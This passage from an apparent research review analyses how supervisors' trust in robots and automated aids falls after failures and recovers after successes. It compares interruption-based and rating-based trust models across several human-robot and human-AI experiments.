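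An ordinary success may have raised trust as much as the apology did. In the order Naderi and colleagues present their results, trust rose from 65.2 at the end of the delivery task to 74.2 when the robot succeeded at counting. This gain of 9.0 points, compared with 8.6 from the first apology, left trust only slightly below its earlier peak. But they say they randomised the order of the tasks, so these averages may not match the sequence individual students experienced.

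Tabatabaei and colleagues compared three ways a robot could respond to its own failure: staying silent, apologising vaguely by saying that something might have gone wrong, or apologising for the exact mistake and correcting it where possible. When the robot had missed a piece or put one in the wrong place, both kinds of apology left trust higher than silence did. Naming and correcting the mistake was not significantly better than apologising vaguely. After a 15-second freeze, it made no difference whether the robot spoke.

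Participants gave these ratings at the end of the puzzle in which the robot failed, so the ratings show that speaking limits the loss of trust, but not that it repairs trust later. The result still makes sense if people were judging the robot's ability. A robot that notices its own mistakes can tell a supervisor when to step in, so it is safer to rely on than one that carries on with an empty gripper. A promise to do better does not show that the robot can notice its mistakes.

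### Bias or sound inference

The likelihood ratios showed that giving a rare failure extra weight is not necessarily a bias. But even someone who weights every outcome equally will lose more trust from a failure than she gains from a success if her trust is above one half.

This follows from the Beta model with both weights set to 1. If n is α + β before the attempt, then

- a success raises trust by (1 − t) / (n + 1)
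- a failure lowers trust by t / (n + 1)

When trust is t, the loss after a failure is t / (1 − t) times the gain after a success. At a trust of 0.75, for example, a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it. Average trust at the end of Yang and colleagues' experiment was 71 out of 100, for which the formula gives a ratio of 2.4, and they observed ratios of 2.6 and 3.1. The comparison is approximate because a trust rating is not quite an estimate of probability, but it leaves little of the difference between losses and gains for a bias to explain.

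If people were only counting successes and failures, the ratio of loss to gain should have been about 1.3 in the group with the least reliable aid, where trust ended at 57, and over 4 in the group with the most reliable aid, where it ended at 82. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the gains and losses, which fits the counting explanation less well. But with around 25 people in each group, they could easily have missed an effect.

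Even if a failure affects trust more than a success does, people can still trust a good system overall because it rarely fails. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gave each failure 1.5 times the weight of a success. With a robot that was 90% reliable, the total trust lost was only 13% of the total gained. The paper attributes this to how rarely the robot failed, which roughly fits the result for that robot. But when the robot was 30% reliable, failures outnumbered successes by more than two to one and losses were still only 53% of gains, so something else in the simulation must have limited the losses.

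A better test would use people whose trust is already below one half. Someone who weighs outcomes equally should gain more trust from a success than they lose from a failure, while someone with a strong enough bias toward failures would still lose more. This range also matters most for trust repair, because a supervisor who has just watched a can fall is more likely to be in it. Equal weighting could explain why successes raised trust most among the least trusting people in the table-clearing experiment by Chen and colleagues, but the pattern may also arise because people who already rate their trust at 6 out of 7 have less room to raise it.

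## Why interventions and reported trust give different answers

The estimate that easy successes restore no trust was based on when students interrupted the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava repeated the shelf task, asked students to rate their trust after every pick-up, and found that easy successes raised the ratings almost exactly as much as hard ones. The robot's success rates were nearly the same in both experiments, so they do not readily explain the different results.

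### A second task and a rating after every pick-up

Eleven first- and second-year non-engineering students supervised 30 easy and 30 hard pick-ups in random order. The robot succeeded on 96% of the easy pick-ups it attempted and 75% of the hard ones. It asked for help on 10% of the easy pick-ups and 30% of the hard ones.

The main change was a second task on another screen. A ball moved at a slow or normal speed, and the student had to keep the mouse cursor inside it for a total of five seconds. The tracking score was five seconds divided by the time this took, so a student who needed six seconds scored 83%. A score of 75% or more earned a fraction of a point. Students who interrupted the robot always scored below 75%.

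After each pick-up, students rated their trust on an 11-point scale. The average was 7.38 after an easy success and 7.36 after a hard one. These averages also depend on how much students trusted the robot beforehand, so Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a linear model to the ratings:

new trust = 0.92 × old trust + effect of the event + noise

The table gives the estimated effects and the change in trust each would produce in a student who starts at 4 or at 7.

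| Event | Effect | Change from 4 | Change from 7 | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy success | 0.76 | +0.44 | +0.20 | 7.38 |
| Hard success | 0.78 | +0.46 | +0.22 | 7.36 |
| Easy failure | −0.38 | −0.70 | −0.94 | 6.36 |
| Hard failure | −0.43 | −0.75 | −0.99 | 6.68 |
| Request for help, easy | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.30 | 7.30 |
| Request for help, hard | 0.52 | +0.20 | −0.04 | 6.98 |
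| Interruption | −0.12 | −0.44 | −0.68 | 6.17 |

The effects are easy to misread because trust also shrinks by 8% at every step. A student whose trust is 7 loses 0.56 points this way, so an easy success raises her trust by only 0.20 points. Mangalindan and Srivastava take the positive effects of asking for help as a sign that it can repair and increase trust. But in their model, a request on a hard shelf raises trust only when trust is below 6.5, and a request on an easy shelf only when trust is below 3.25.

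Reported trust after easy and hard successes differs by 0.02 points on this scale. In the two-level model fitted to interruptions, the chance of restoring trust was zero after one kind of success and 0.64 after the other. Mangalindan and Srivastava do not discuss this conflict between the two measures. The explanations here come from comparing the two designs, and nobody has tested them directly.

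### Easy shelves reveal little about trust

Interruptions measure trust less well for easy pick-ups than for hard ones, because even wary students let the robot try a pick-up from an open shelf. Ratings measure trust equally well for both.

Mangalindan and Srivastava estimated how strongly the two measures are linked. Their formula for a hard pick-up is

P(let the robot try) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = 0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7

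Engagement is the student's involvement in the ball task, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model estimates it from tracking scores, and the average scores correspond to about 8.5. At that level, when a student's trust rises from 4 to 7, the chance that they let the robot try a hard pick-up rises only from 82% to 89%. For an easy pick-up, the chance rises from 99.0% to 99.3%.

A three-point rise in the ratings would be a large recovery, but it is hard to see in the interruptions. Researchers would need roughly 400 hard attempts at each level of trust to reliably detect a change from 82% to 89%. The shelf experiment had far fewer than that when trust was low.

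*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that when a person already agrees with an AI's suggestion, accepting it does not show why they relied on the AI. Similarly, when a supervisor expects any robot to manage an open shelf, not intervening reveals little about why they relied on this one.

Weak evidence should make an estimate imprecise, though, and there is no obvious reason for it to push the estimate to zero. The two-level model estimates the effect of easy successes from what students do at the next obstacle, where they do reveal their trust. But the same behaviour can have two explanations. Suppose a student interrupts a hard pick-up, watches three easy successes, lets the robot try the next hard one and never interrupts again. The easy successes may have restored her trust, or she may have stayed wary, let the robot try anyway, and regained her trust when it succeeded.

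The plausibility of the second explanation depends on how often wary students take that chance. The model's estimate of 43% is imprecise, and if the true figure is much lower, easy successes account for more of the recovery.

Counting repeat interruptions would help to separate the two explanations without assuming any hidden state. Students in the shelf experiment interrupted about 120 hard pick-ups, and they saw an average of nearly two easy successes between hard attempts. If easy successes restore trust, students who interrupted one hard pick-up should have been less likely to interrupt the next after seeing three or four easy successes than after seeing none.

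The delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues had less of this problem. Only people with low trust made easy deliveries by hand, and they did so about half the time, so making an easy delivery by hand was strong evidence of low trust. Successes in this experiment restored some trust. We would expect this if successes also restored trust in the shelf task but uninformative easy choices hid the effect. However, the hard deliveries could account for all of the restored trust in the delivery experiment.

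### Only some students see a hard success

The robot can succeed at a hard pick-up only if the student lets it try. Wary students interrupted more than half of these attempts, so the students who saw a hard success may already have been closest to trusting the robot again. Almost everyone saw the easy successes, including students whose trust no success would have restored.

The two-level model partly accounts for this, because it estimates the effect of a success separately for high and low trust. But it assumes that all low-trust students are alike. If some are mildly doubtful and others deeply doubtful, most of the low-trust students who see a hard success will be only mildly doubtful.

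The fitted numbers limit how much this selection can explain. On 100 occasions when a student in low trust faces a hard pick-up that the robot would complete, she allows 43 attempts, and the success restores her trust on 64% of those, or about 28 occasions. If difficulty didn't matter, any success would have restored her trust on those 28 occasions. She would have let the robot try almost every time if the shelf had been open, so an easy success should have restored her trust at least 28% of the time.

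The actual estimate was zero, with a standard error of 9 points, so selection alone doesn't explain it if the standard errors are roughly right. But selection could explain a good part of the gap between easy and hard successes, and the 64% is uncertain. If the true figure were 37%, one standard error lower, then with selection an easy success could restore trust only 16% of the time, which is within two standard errors of zero.

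Selection matters much less for the ratings. Calculating backwards from the linear model gives an average prior trust of about 7.0 for students who interrupted a hard pick-up and about 7.2 for those who saw a hard success. Only about one hard attempt in ten ended in an interruption, so leaving those students out raises the average rating after hard successes by a few hundredths of a point. Even with that increase, the average was no higher than after easy successes.

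### Trust in the robot and readiness to risk an obstacle

In the 2023 version of the shelf experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues define the hidden state as the person's perception of how well the robot can be expected to perform. But the model has to learn this state from interruptions, and about 19 in 20 interruptions in the later shelf experiment happened at an obstacle. "Low trust" in the model therefore mostly means that a student is likely to stop the robot from reaching around an obstacle.

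If so, the two results are compatible. After ten successful pick-ups from open shelves, a student may rate the robot higher overall but still reach for the joystick when the next can stands behind an obstacle, because the easy successes have not made her readier to take that risk. This is consistent with the experiment by Soh and colleagues, in which people who had seen only easy successes stayed wary of hard tasks.

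Interruptions also depend on more than what people think of the robot. In the formula for hard pick-ups, a fall in engagement from 8.5 to 5 has the same effect as a fall in trust from 7 to 0. This link may partly exist because interrupting lowers engagement, since students who interrupted always did badly at tracking the ball. But Mangalindan and Srivastava report an interruption rate of 9.5%, compared with 17.3% in the 2023 experiment, which had no second task. They suggest that divided attention explains the drop. Better performance can't explain it, because the robot in 2023 was more successful at hard pick-ups.

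The formula also suggests that the hidden low-trust state includes more than a low trust rating. It predicts that a student with no trust and average engagement would interrupt only a third of hard pick-ups, whereas students in the model's low-trust state interrupted 57%. The missing second task probably explains some of the difference, but the low-trust state could also include a dislike of risk.

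*Do We Know What They Know We Know* (2026) describes a sharper split between trust and reliance. Students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, which the paper attributes to social barriers to asking an expert. Supervising a robot involves no such barrier, but the study does show that people's choices can be a poor guide even to which of two sources they trust more.

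The hidden state rose with students' own trust ratings, which is evidence against this explanation. But a student who distrusts the robot near obstacles will probably also give it a lower overall rating, so the hidden state and the ratings can rise and fall together across a session and still respond differently to a single easy success.

Chen and colleagues' bottles-first result also suggests that general trust and willingness to take risks are partly connected, at least when no failure has made people wary of the riskier jobs.

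Researchers could test this idea directly by asking students for two trust ratings after every pick-up, one for open shelves and one for obstructed shelves. If the idea is right, easy successes after a failure at an obstructed shelf should raise the open-shelf rating and leave the obstructed-shelf rating nearly unchanged.

### One effect at every level of trust

In the two-level model, easy and hard successes differ only when trust is low. A student whose trust is high keeps it after either kind. The linear model can't represent this pattern because it gives each event the same effect at every level of trust. If a hard success adds 0.02 points more than an easy one when trust is 7, it must also do so when trust is 3.

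Most of the ratings seem to have come from students who trusted the robot fairly well. The average was above 6 after everything except interruptions on easy shelves, where it was 5. Suppose trust was below 5 before one success in ten, and in those cases a hard success raised it by 0.4 points more than an easy one, but at higher levels of trust there was no difference. Averaged over all successes, the gap would be about 0.04 points. The linear model could therefore show almost no advantage for hard successes even if they had a substantial one among the students who trusted the robot least.

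The same limitation weakens the evidence that easy successes help wary students. The table's gain of 0.44 points from a starting level of 4 comes from a line fitted mostly to higher ratings. The model also applies the same multiplier of 0.92 to every student, so it would predict a larger rise from a lower starting point even if wary students had barely responded to easy successes.

Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving each event its own multiplier and constant, so their model could show that a failure reduces trust more when trust is high. With separate multipliers for easy and hard successes, the shelf ratings could show whether the two kinds of success affect trust differently when trust is low.

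A model can also use different equations in different circumstances. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. They could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They reported rises and falls in their trust as they worked.

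The researchers fitted one linear equation for times when the robots were finding survivors faster than a benchmark based on the mission so far, and another for times when they were slower. This allowed trust to respond differently to good and bad performance, which an ordinary linear model might miss. Because the model switches equations based on performance rather than trust, it doesn't show whether difficulty matters more when trust is low. A version for the shelf task could switch equations when a student's rating falls below 5.

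### How much the small samples matter

Mangalindan and Srivastava give no standard errors for their effects. Given the noise in their model and the approximately 280 easy and 155 hard successes the students saw, the standard error of the difference between the two effects should be roughly 0.08 points. The data are then compatible with anything from a slight advantage for easy successes to an advantage of 0.18 points per success for hard ones.

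That upper figure is small on an 11-point scale but large compared with the effect of a success. At a trust of 7, an easy success adds 0.20 points, so a hard success could add nearly twice as much. Given these ratings, hard successes could still restore more trust than easy ones. The ratings are harder to reconcile with easy successes having no effect, because the gain of 0.20 has a standard error of only about 0.05.

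Both calculations treat the trials as independent, but 11 people produced all of them, so differences between people make the true uncertainty larger. Williams and colleagues classed 59% of their participants as ambivalent, 33% as pessimistic and 8% as optimistic, based on how their trust changed. Pessimists lost trust faster than they gained it, and optimists did the reverse. Models fitted to these groups had a lower maximum error on new data than one fitted to everyone together.

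The labels need some caution, because in the equations fitted to the pessimistic group, better performance lowers trust. Still, if a third of people are slow to regain trust, a group of 11 could easily include two such people or six. The original shelf experiment had three times as many students, but few hard successes when trust was low. Chance differences between the two groups of students could explain some of the conflict even if neither measure is flawed.

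### The case for the original reading

Students gave 60 ratings in about an hour, each right after seeing what the robot had done. Some may have raised their rating after any success and lowered it after any failure, judging the latest result more than what they expected next. Interruptions are less likely to have this problem, because a student who stops the robot gives up the chance of three points and has to do the work herself. If this explanation is right, the ratings overstate how much an easy success restores trust.

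The ball may also have distracted students from the difference between easy and hard successes. A student watching the other screen might notice that the can had reached the bin but not how neatly the arm had gone around an obstacle. Students in the original shelf experiment had nothing else to watch, so a hard success might have impressed them more. If so, both results could be correct under their own conditions.

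The estimate of zero also appeared in two separate groups of students. A designer who wants fewer interruptions may care more about what supervisors do at the next obstacle than about their general opinion of the robot. The original result is still reasonable evidence that a few easy successes do little to change that behaviour, but it fits the ratings poorly as a claim about trust in general.

A robot's success in practice doesn't show which trust model is right. Mangalindan and Srivastava tested a robot that estimated trust from interruptions and tracking scores, then used the linear model to decide when to ask for help. With five new participants, its median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and people interrupted it 16 times instead of 23. Some of that drop must come from asking itself, because people can't interrupt attempts the robot doesn't make. The robot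 that used the two-level model also outperformed the one it was compared with, even though the two models disagree about easy successes.

Existing data could answer more of this question. Mangalindan and Srivastava recorded ratings and interruptions from the same students on the same trials, so fitting the two-level model to the interruptions would show whether the estimate is zero again. But the students interrupted at most about 60 times, which may be too few. The delivery experiment looks more promising because Mangalindan and colleagues asked for a rating after each trial, and wary participants' choices revealed their trust on easy jobs as well as hard ones.

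## Whether failing at an easy task does more damage

If a supervisor loses more trust when a robot drops a can from an open shelf than when it drops one from behind an obstacle, she has more to regain after the easier task. She may also need different evidence to regain it. After a failure behind an obstacle, she might doubt the robot's reach, and only another obstacle can test that. After a failure in the open, she might suspect that something is broken, and one impressive reach around an obstacle would not rule that out.

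The shelf experiments do not settle the question. In the two-level model, trust fell from high to low with probability 0.71 after an easy failure or interruption and 0.33 after a hard one, but the 2023 version showed the opposite pattern. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's ratings, the two kinds of failure did almost equal damage. The robot seldom failed on open shelves, so all of these figures are based on few cases. Experiments in which the researchers decide where the errors occur provide better evidence.

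### Missed targets

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two such experiments in the journal *Human Factors* in 2006. People searched for targets with an imperfect automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and these errors were either misses or false alarms, in which the aid reported a target that wasn't there.

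In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials. They also needed less evidence before reporting a target, and they did worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

In the first experiment, an aid that missed only easy targets found all the difficult ones, but people distrusted it on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. This is a natural mistake if people assume that a system that can't see an obvious target can't see a faint one either. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who sees the robot drop a can in the open might become quicker to stop it at an obstacle.

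The first experiment isolates the effect of difficulty better, because the errors were either all on easy trials or all on difficult ones. In the second, the aid that failed on easy trials also failed on difficult ones, so people may have reacted to its failing on both kinds of trial as well as to how easy some of the trials were.

### Excuses for failure

The usual explanation is that people excuse a failure when the task is hard but not when it is easy. This comes from attribution theory, which describes how people decide what caused an event. In the psychologist Bernard Weiner's version, people who see a failure ask whether the actor could control the cause and whether the cause is stable, meaning likely to produce the same failure again. If the robot knocks over a can behind an obstacle, the supervisor can blame the obstacle. If it drops one in the open, she can blame only the robot,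 and a defect in the robot will still be there at the next shelf.

*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) tested this account in three online experiments. In the first, 286 people forecast students' first-year grades with help from a system. The system's forecasts were close to perfect for five rounds, wrong by more than 20% in the sixth, and close to perfect again in the last six. Everyone saw the same forecasts, but the experimenters told half the participants that the system was an algorithm with fixed rules and the other half that it was an AI that learned from data. After the error, trust averaged 57 out of 100 in the "algorithm" and 67 in the "AI". People thought the algorithm was more likely to make a similar error again, which fits the idea that stable causes do more damage to trust.

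The effect of difficulty was much weaker. People who found grades harder to forecast thought the system had less control over its error. People who thought it had less control expected fewer repeats, and those who expected fewer repeats were more satisfied. Each link was statistically significant, but multiplying the three estimates (0.233 × 0.122 × 0.109) gives a combined effect of only about 0.003 points of satisfaction for each extra point of perceived difficulty on a seven-point scale. The same calculation gives 0.12 points for the label. People may well have excused the system because the task was hard, but this made almost no difference to how satisfied they were.

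The second experiment varied difficulty directly. Its 657 participants forecast the prices of either stocks or cryptocurrencies, and the experimenters told them that cryptocurrency prices were much less stable. The system was again accurate apart from one error of almost 20%. Trust after the error averaged 63.2 for stocks and 66.6 for cryptocurrencies, a small but significant difference.

A good forecaster will sometimes be wrong by 20% about a cryptocurrency but hardly ever about a stable stock. The same error is stronger evidence of a poor system when it is about the stock, so someone who followed Bayes' rule would lose more trust after it. People who lose more trust when a system fails at an easy task may therefore not be making excuses for its failures at hard ones.

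Candrian and Scherer also conclude that a difficult task removes the effect of the label. For stocks, trust in the algorithm was 7 points lower than trust in the AI, a significant gap. For cryptocurrencies, it was 2 points lower, which was not significant. But the two gaps did not differ significantly (p = 0.122), so the evidence on trust is only suggestive. The evidence on satisfaction is a little better, because there the gaps did differ significantly.

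This experiment also followed trust through six good forecasts after the error. Trust recovered about as fast after an error on stocks, the easier task, as after an error on cryptocurrencies. Trust in the AI rose by about 1.2 points a round for stocks and 1.1 for cryptocurrencies, and trust in the algorithm rose by about 0.7 points for both. The stock error did slightly more damage, so at these rates people who had seen it needed three or four more good forecasts to reach the same level of trust as people who had seen the cryptocurrency error.

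That is also mild evidence against hard successes having a large advantage. After the error, the cryptocurrency group saw only hard successes and the stock group saw only easy ones, so trust should have risen faster in the cryptocurrency group if hard successes repair much more of it. Candrian and Scherer warn against comparing the groups directly, though, because the groups saw different prices and the cryptocurrency group had slightly less trust to regain.

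In the third experiment, 561 people forecast stock prices, and half were told why the error had happened. The explanation did not raise trust immediately, but trust in the algorithm then rose by about 1.7 points a round, compared with 0.9 without an explanation. The explanation made no difference to trust in the AI, presumably because people were readier to see its error as temporary. Explaining a failure may therefore help ordinary successes restore more trust when the failure would otherwise look permanent.

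### Errors that people notice

People may also lose more trust after failures on easy tasks simply because those failures are easier to notice. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), a study of brain activity in people watching automation make mistakes, argues for this explanation.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that failing at an easy task does more damage. Participants read 30 sentences in which shoppers had described a laptop or a jacket, each with a label that a classifier had supposedly chosen. They said whether each label was correct, without ever learning the right answer, and then estimated how many of the 30 labels had been right.

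Everyone in an earlier group that sorted the same sentences got the easy ones right, such as one that asked for pockets and a hood. In that group, 70–80% got the "difficult" ones right and 40–60% got the "impossible" ones right, about the same as guessing. Three of the classifiers made eight errors each, so all three were 73% accurate, but each made its errors on a different kind of sentence. The 45 participants assigned to each classifier estimated its accuracy at 66% when the errors were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on impossible ones.

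The table converts these averages into numbers of labels, along with how many labels people had rejected as they went along.

| Where the eight errors fell | Labels people rejected | Errors they estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Difficult sentences | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Impossible sentences | 4.2 | 6.6 |

People who saw errors on easy sentences rejected about eleven labels and later estimated about ten errors, so they don't seem to have given obvious errors extra weight after catching them. The other groups missed many of the errors, partly because people accepted a label when they were unsure. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes also come to mind more easily afterwards. There is little support for that here, because the easy-error group was the only one that estimated fewer errors than the number of labels it had rejected.

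This explanation applies poorly to the shelf robot, since a can on the floor is obvious wherever it fell from. It matters more for systems whose work is hard to check, where it affects successes too. Two other classifiers made no errors. People estimated 95% accuracy for the one that labelled 30 easy sentences, but only 82% for the one that labelled a mixture of easy, difficult and impossible sentences. Some of the second classifier's hard successes had evidently looked like failures, and a hard success can't restore much trust if the supervisor can't tell that it was a success.

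### Missed people near a railway

Easy failures can also do more damage when people can see every mistake. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), 33 participants viewed 48 sequences of ten images, taken from a train, that showed people on or near the tracks. Red patches marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected, and the original images appeared alongside. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

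Ratings averaged 95.0 when the AI found everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people who were easy to see. Hard misses therefore lowered ratings by about 29 points, and easy misses lowered them by about 12 more. Participants made some allowance for difficulty, but most of the drop after an easy miss came from missing anyone at all. Two later experiments used only the harder misses, so the 12-point difference comes from the first experiment alone.

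Difficulty may not explain all 12 of those points either. People who are hard to see are often far away, where the train has more time to brake. The next table separates the ratings by where the missed person was.

| Position of the missed person | Hard to see | Easy to see |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, within 40 metres | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| In the train's path, farther away | 56.9–62.3 | 45.7 |
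| Outside its path, within 40 metres | 68.6 | 63.7 |
| Outside its path, farther away | 76.5–81.9 | 66.9 |

Participants rated the AI lower for missing someone easy to see than for missing someone hard to see, except in the most dangerous position, where the reverse was true. Danger generally affected ratings more than difficulty did, even though a video had told participants that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. In a second experiment, misses lowered ratings more than false alarms did only when the person or object was close to the train.

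Timing may also have contributed. Müller points out that people in the images tended to look small at first and larger later. In a hard miss, the AI was often slow to find someone, whereas in an easy miss it had often lost someone it had already found. Losing a person looks like a malfunction regardless of how easy that person is to see.

One comparison suggests that an AI's correct work offsets easy misses less than hard ones. Participants rated each image separately and also rated the whole sequence. The separate ratings averaged 5.5 points lower for easy misses than for hard ones, but the gap was 12.3 points in the ratings of the whole sequence. If people had judged the sequence by simply averaging their ratings of the images, the two gaps would have been the same.

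Participants rated the AI no higher for detecting someone barely visible than for detecting someone obvious. This is weak evidence against the idea that people give hard successes extra weight, because many participants started from the maximum score and subtracted points for mistakes, so they couldn't reward outstanding work. They also judged each sequence separately, so the ratings don't show how trust builds up or recovers. Perfect sequences scored about 95 in all three experiments, whatever kinds of mistake the AI made in other sequences.

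### Bids after easy and hard errors

In the diagram study by Anthis and colleagues, errors on easy diagrams did not clearly reduce what people would pay to use the tool more than errors on hard ones did. The 577 participants watched ten attempts with one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid an average of $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones (p = 0.161). The researchers had predicted a larger drop after easy errors because they expected those errors to make the tool seem less predictable.

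Difficulty may still matter, because with a standard error of about one cent, easy errors could have lowered bids by as much as three or four cents more than hard ones. For comparison, two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. The study does suggest that a difference of five cents, the smallest the researchers had considered meaningful, is unlikely.

Participants also rated statements about how useful AI was to them, before and after the tasks. Easy errors did harm these ratings more than hard errors, by 0.09 points (p = 0.036). Anthis and colleagues take this to suggest that difficulty can change beliefs about a tool without changing what people will pay for it. But they used one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07 for the ratings, so the contrast with the bids is slight.

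### Why the results differ

Anthis and colleagues suggest that their participants could see where the tool tended to fail. The diagrams went from simplest to most complex or the reverse, so the errors came in an obvious block. Someone who knows a tool fails on simple diagrams can avoid using it for those without distrusting it in general.

Averaging the bids could also have hidden the effect of learning the pattern. Suppose people who saw easy errors bid five cents less on simple diagrams and five cents more on complex ones. Their average bid would not change, even though the errors had changed their reliance a great deal. Anthis and colleagues compared averages across all the diagrams, but other researchers could use their published data to analyze bids on simple and complex diagrams separately.

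The people who used the target-detection aid seem not to have learned its pattern of errors, or at least not to have acted on it, since their distrust spread to the difficult trials. Madhavan and colleagues recommend telling operators specifically what an aid can't do. Telling these people might have limited their distrust to the easy trials.

Before they bid, participants in the diagram study also saw a summary of how many errors the tool had made, so hard errors couldn't go uncounted because people overlooked them, as many did in the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues. But noticing can't fully explain why easy errors do harm. In the maths test experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, everyone learned whether ChatGPT's answer was right, and an easy failure still lowered belief in it more than a hard one.

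Familiarity with AI may also matter. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid roughly ten cents less than those who saw five hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that it can fail at simple things. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but each condition had fewer than 100 people in total, so the subgroup was small and the result needs to be replicated.

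The most consistent finding is that people judge a system more harshly after it fails at something easy, though often only slightly. The ratings in the forecasting, sentence and railway experiments, along with the bids, fit the idea that easy failures affect what people say but not what they do. But people in the target-detection experiments also disagreed more with the aid's advice, so the conflict is partly between different studies of behaviour. Whether people rely on a system less after an easy failure probably depends on whether they can tell where it will fail next.

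Trust may be easier to restore after a failure at an easy task, even if that failure does more damage. After the robot drops a can in the open, it will soon attempt the same task many more times, and even a wary supervisor will usually let it. If it knocks over a can behind an obstacle, she may lose less trust but stop the robot at the next obstacle, before it can show that it has improved. However, a supervisor who has decided that the robot has a permanent defect may need to hear what went wrong before ordinary successes restore much of her trust.

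## How soon supervisors rely on the system again

After the robot drops a can, a supervisor may let it try again at the next shelf or keep taking over with the joystick for the rest of the session. The two models fitted to the shelf task differ on how long supervisors take to rely on the robot again and which shelves shorten that time.

### Recovery in the two-level model

Mangalindan and colleagues estimated the chance that a supervisor with low trust in the robot regains that trust after the robot picks up a single can from behind an obstacle.

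| What happens at the obstacle | How often | Chance of restoring trust | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot asks for help | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.043 |
| The supervisor interrupts | 0.67 × 0.57 = 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.046 |
| The robot tries and fails | 0.67 × 0.43 × 0.25 = 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.009 |
| The robot tries and succeeds | 0.67 × 0.43 × 0.75 = 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.138 |

The products add up to 0.236, so if every shelf were obstructed, trust would return after an average of 1/0.236, or about 4 pick-ups. In the experiment, only 30 of the 71 pick-ups were hard, and the estimated chance of trust returning after an easy one is zero. The chance per pick-up therefore falls to 0.236 × 30/71, or about 0.10, and the average wait rises to about 10 pick-ups. By these estimates, her trust would never return if every shelf were open.

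Many supervisors would rely on the system again much sooner or much later than the average. In the experiment's mix, about half would do so within 7 pick-ups, but one in ten would still be wary after 22.

The estimates are also too rough to show that easy successes never restore trust. If an easy success restored trust with probability 0.09, one standard error above the estimate, the average wait on open shelves would be about 13 pick-ups. The wait at obstacles could be longer than 4 pick-ups, because two-fifths of the recoveries in the table follow something other than a success, and the data can't rule out that those other events have no effect on trust. If only hard successes restored trust, a supervisor would need about 7 hard pick-ups, or 17 pick-ups in the experiment's mix of easy and hard ones.

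Supervisors start relying on the robot again before their trust recovers. Even a supervisor whose trust stays low lets the robot try 43% of hard pick-ups, so on average she allows one by the second or third hard pick-up. Only a third of trusting supervisors drop to low trust when the robot fails at an obstacle, and just after such a failure, about 77% would let it try the next obstacle.

Supervisors who regain high trust eventually lose it again, because the robot keeps dropping cans. At the experiment's success rates, they keep it for an average of about 26 pick-ups.

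### Recovery in the linear model

In the model that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to trust ratings, each success changes trust to 0.92 times its previous level, plus 0.76 if the shelf was easy or 0.78 if it was hard. If a failure lowered a student's rating from 7.4 to 6.4, easy successes would raise it to 6.65, 6.88, 7.09, 7.28 and then 7.46, passing the original rating on the fifth. Hard successes would also take five, ending at 7.54.

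Five successes in a row are much less likely at obstacles, where the robot fails a quarter of the time. The model also includes the effects of failures, interruptions and requests for help. Weighting each effect by how often the event happens gives the level at which average trust settles. The table compares these levels with the waits in the two-level model.

| Shelves after the failure | Two-level model: average wait for high trust | Linear model: level where average trust settles |
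|---|---|---|
| Only easy | Never | 8.3 |
| Only hard | 4 pick-ups | 5.4 |
| Each experiment's own mix | 10 pick-ups | 6.9 |

The linear model predicts that average trust will climb from 6.4 back to 7.4 in about nine pick-ups on open shelves. On obstructed shelves, it predicts that average trust will fall further, even though a single hard success raises trust slightly more than an easy one. The linear model therefore supports giving the robot open shelves until the trust rating recovers, whereas the two-level model supports giving it obstructed shelves next.

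The linear model's figure for hard shelves is an uncertain extrapolation, since no student saw a long run of nothing but obstacles. Researchers could easily test the disagreement by giving one group ten open shelves after a failure and another group ten obstructed ones, then comparing what the groups do at the same obstacle.

### When taking over prevents recovery

In the two-level model, hard successes restore trust best, but a wary supervisor interrupts most of the system's attempts at hard tasks, so she rarely sees the successes that would restore her trust.

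The average student in low trust recovers more slowly because she sometimes stops the robot from trying, but she does recover. She needs about 4.2 hard pick-ups to regain trust, and would need about 2.6 if she let the robot try every time. The delay would be much longer for the wariest people. Someone who allowed only one hard attempt in ten, and whose trust only a success could restore, would need about 31 hard pick-ups. With the experiment's mix of pick-ups, that means about 74 in all, more than the whole session contained. The model pools all 33 students, so it can't show whether any of them were like this.

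In the delivery experiment, too, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that people with low trust did not regain it by steering the robot by hand. A successful delivery by the robot restored trust with probability 0.21, but people with low trust sent the robot only about half the time. Counting successes alone, they would need 12 to 14 deliveries to regain trust, compared with about 6 if they always sent the robot.

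The 0.21 partly describes how people come to trust a robot for the first time, because many participants had no lost trust to regain. In the model, a participant had a 94% chance of beginning the experiment in low trust, perhaps because they had seen failures during practice.

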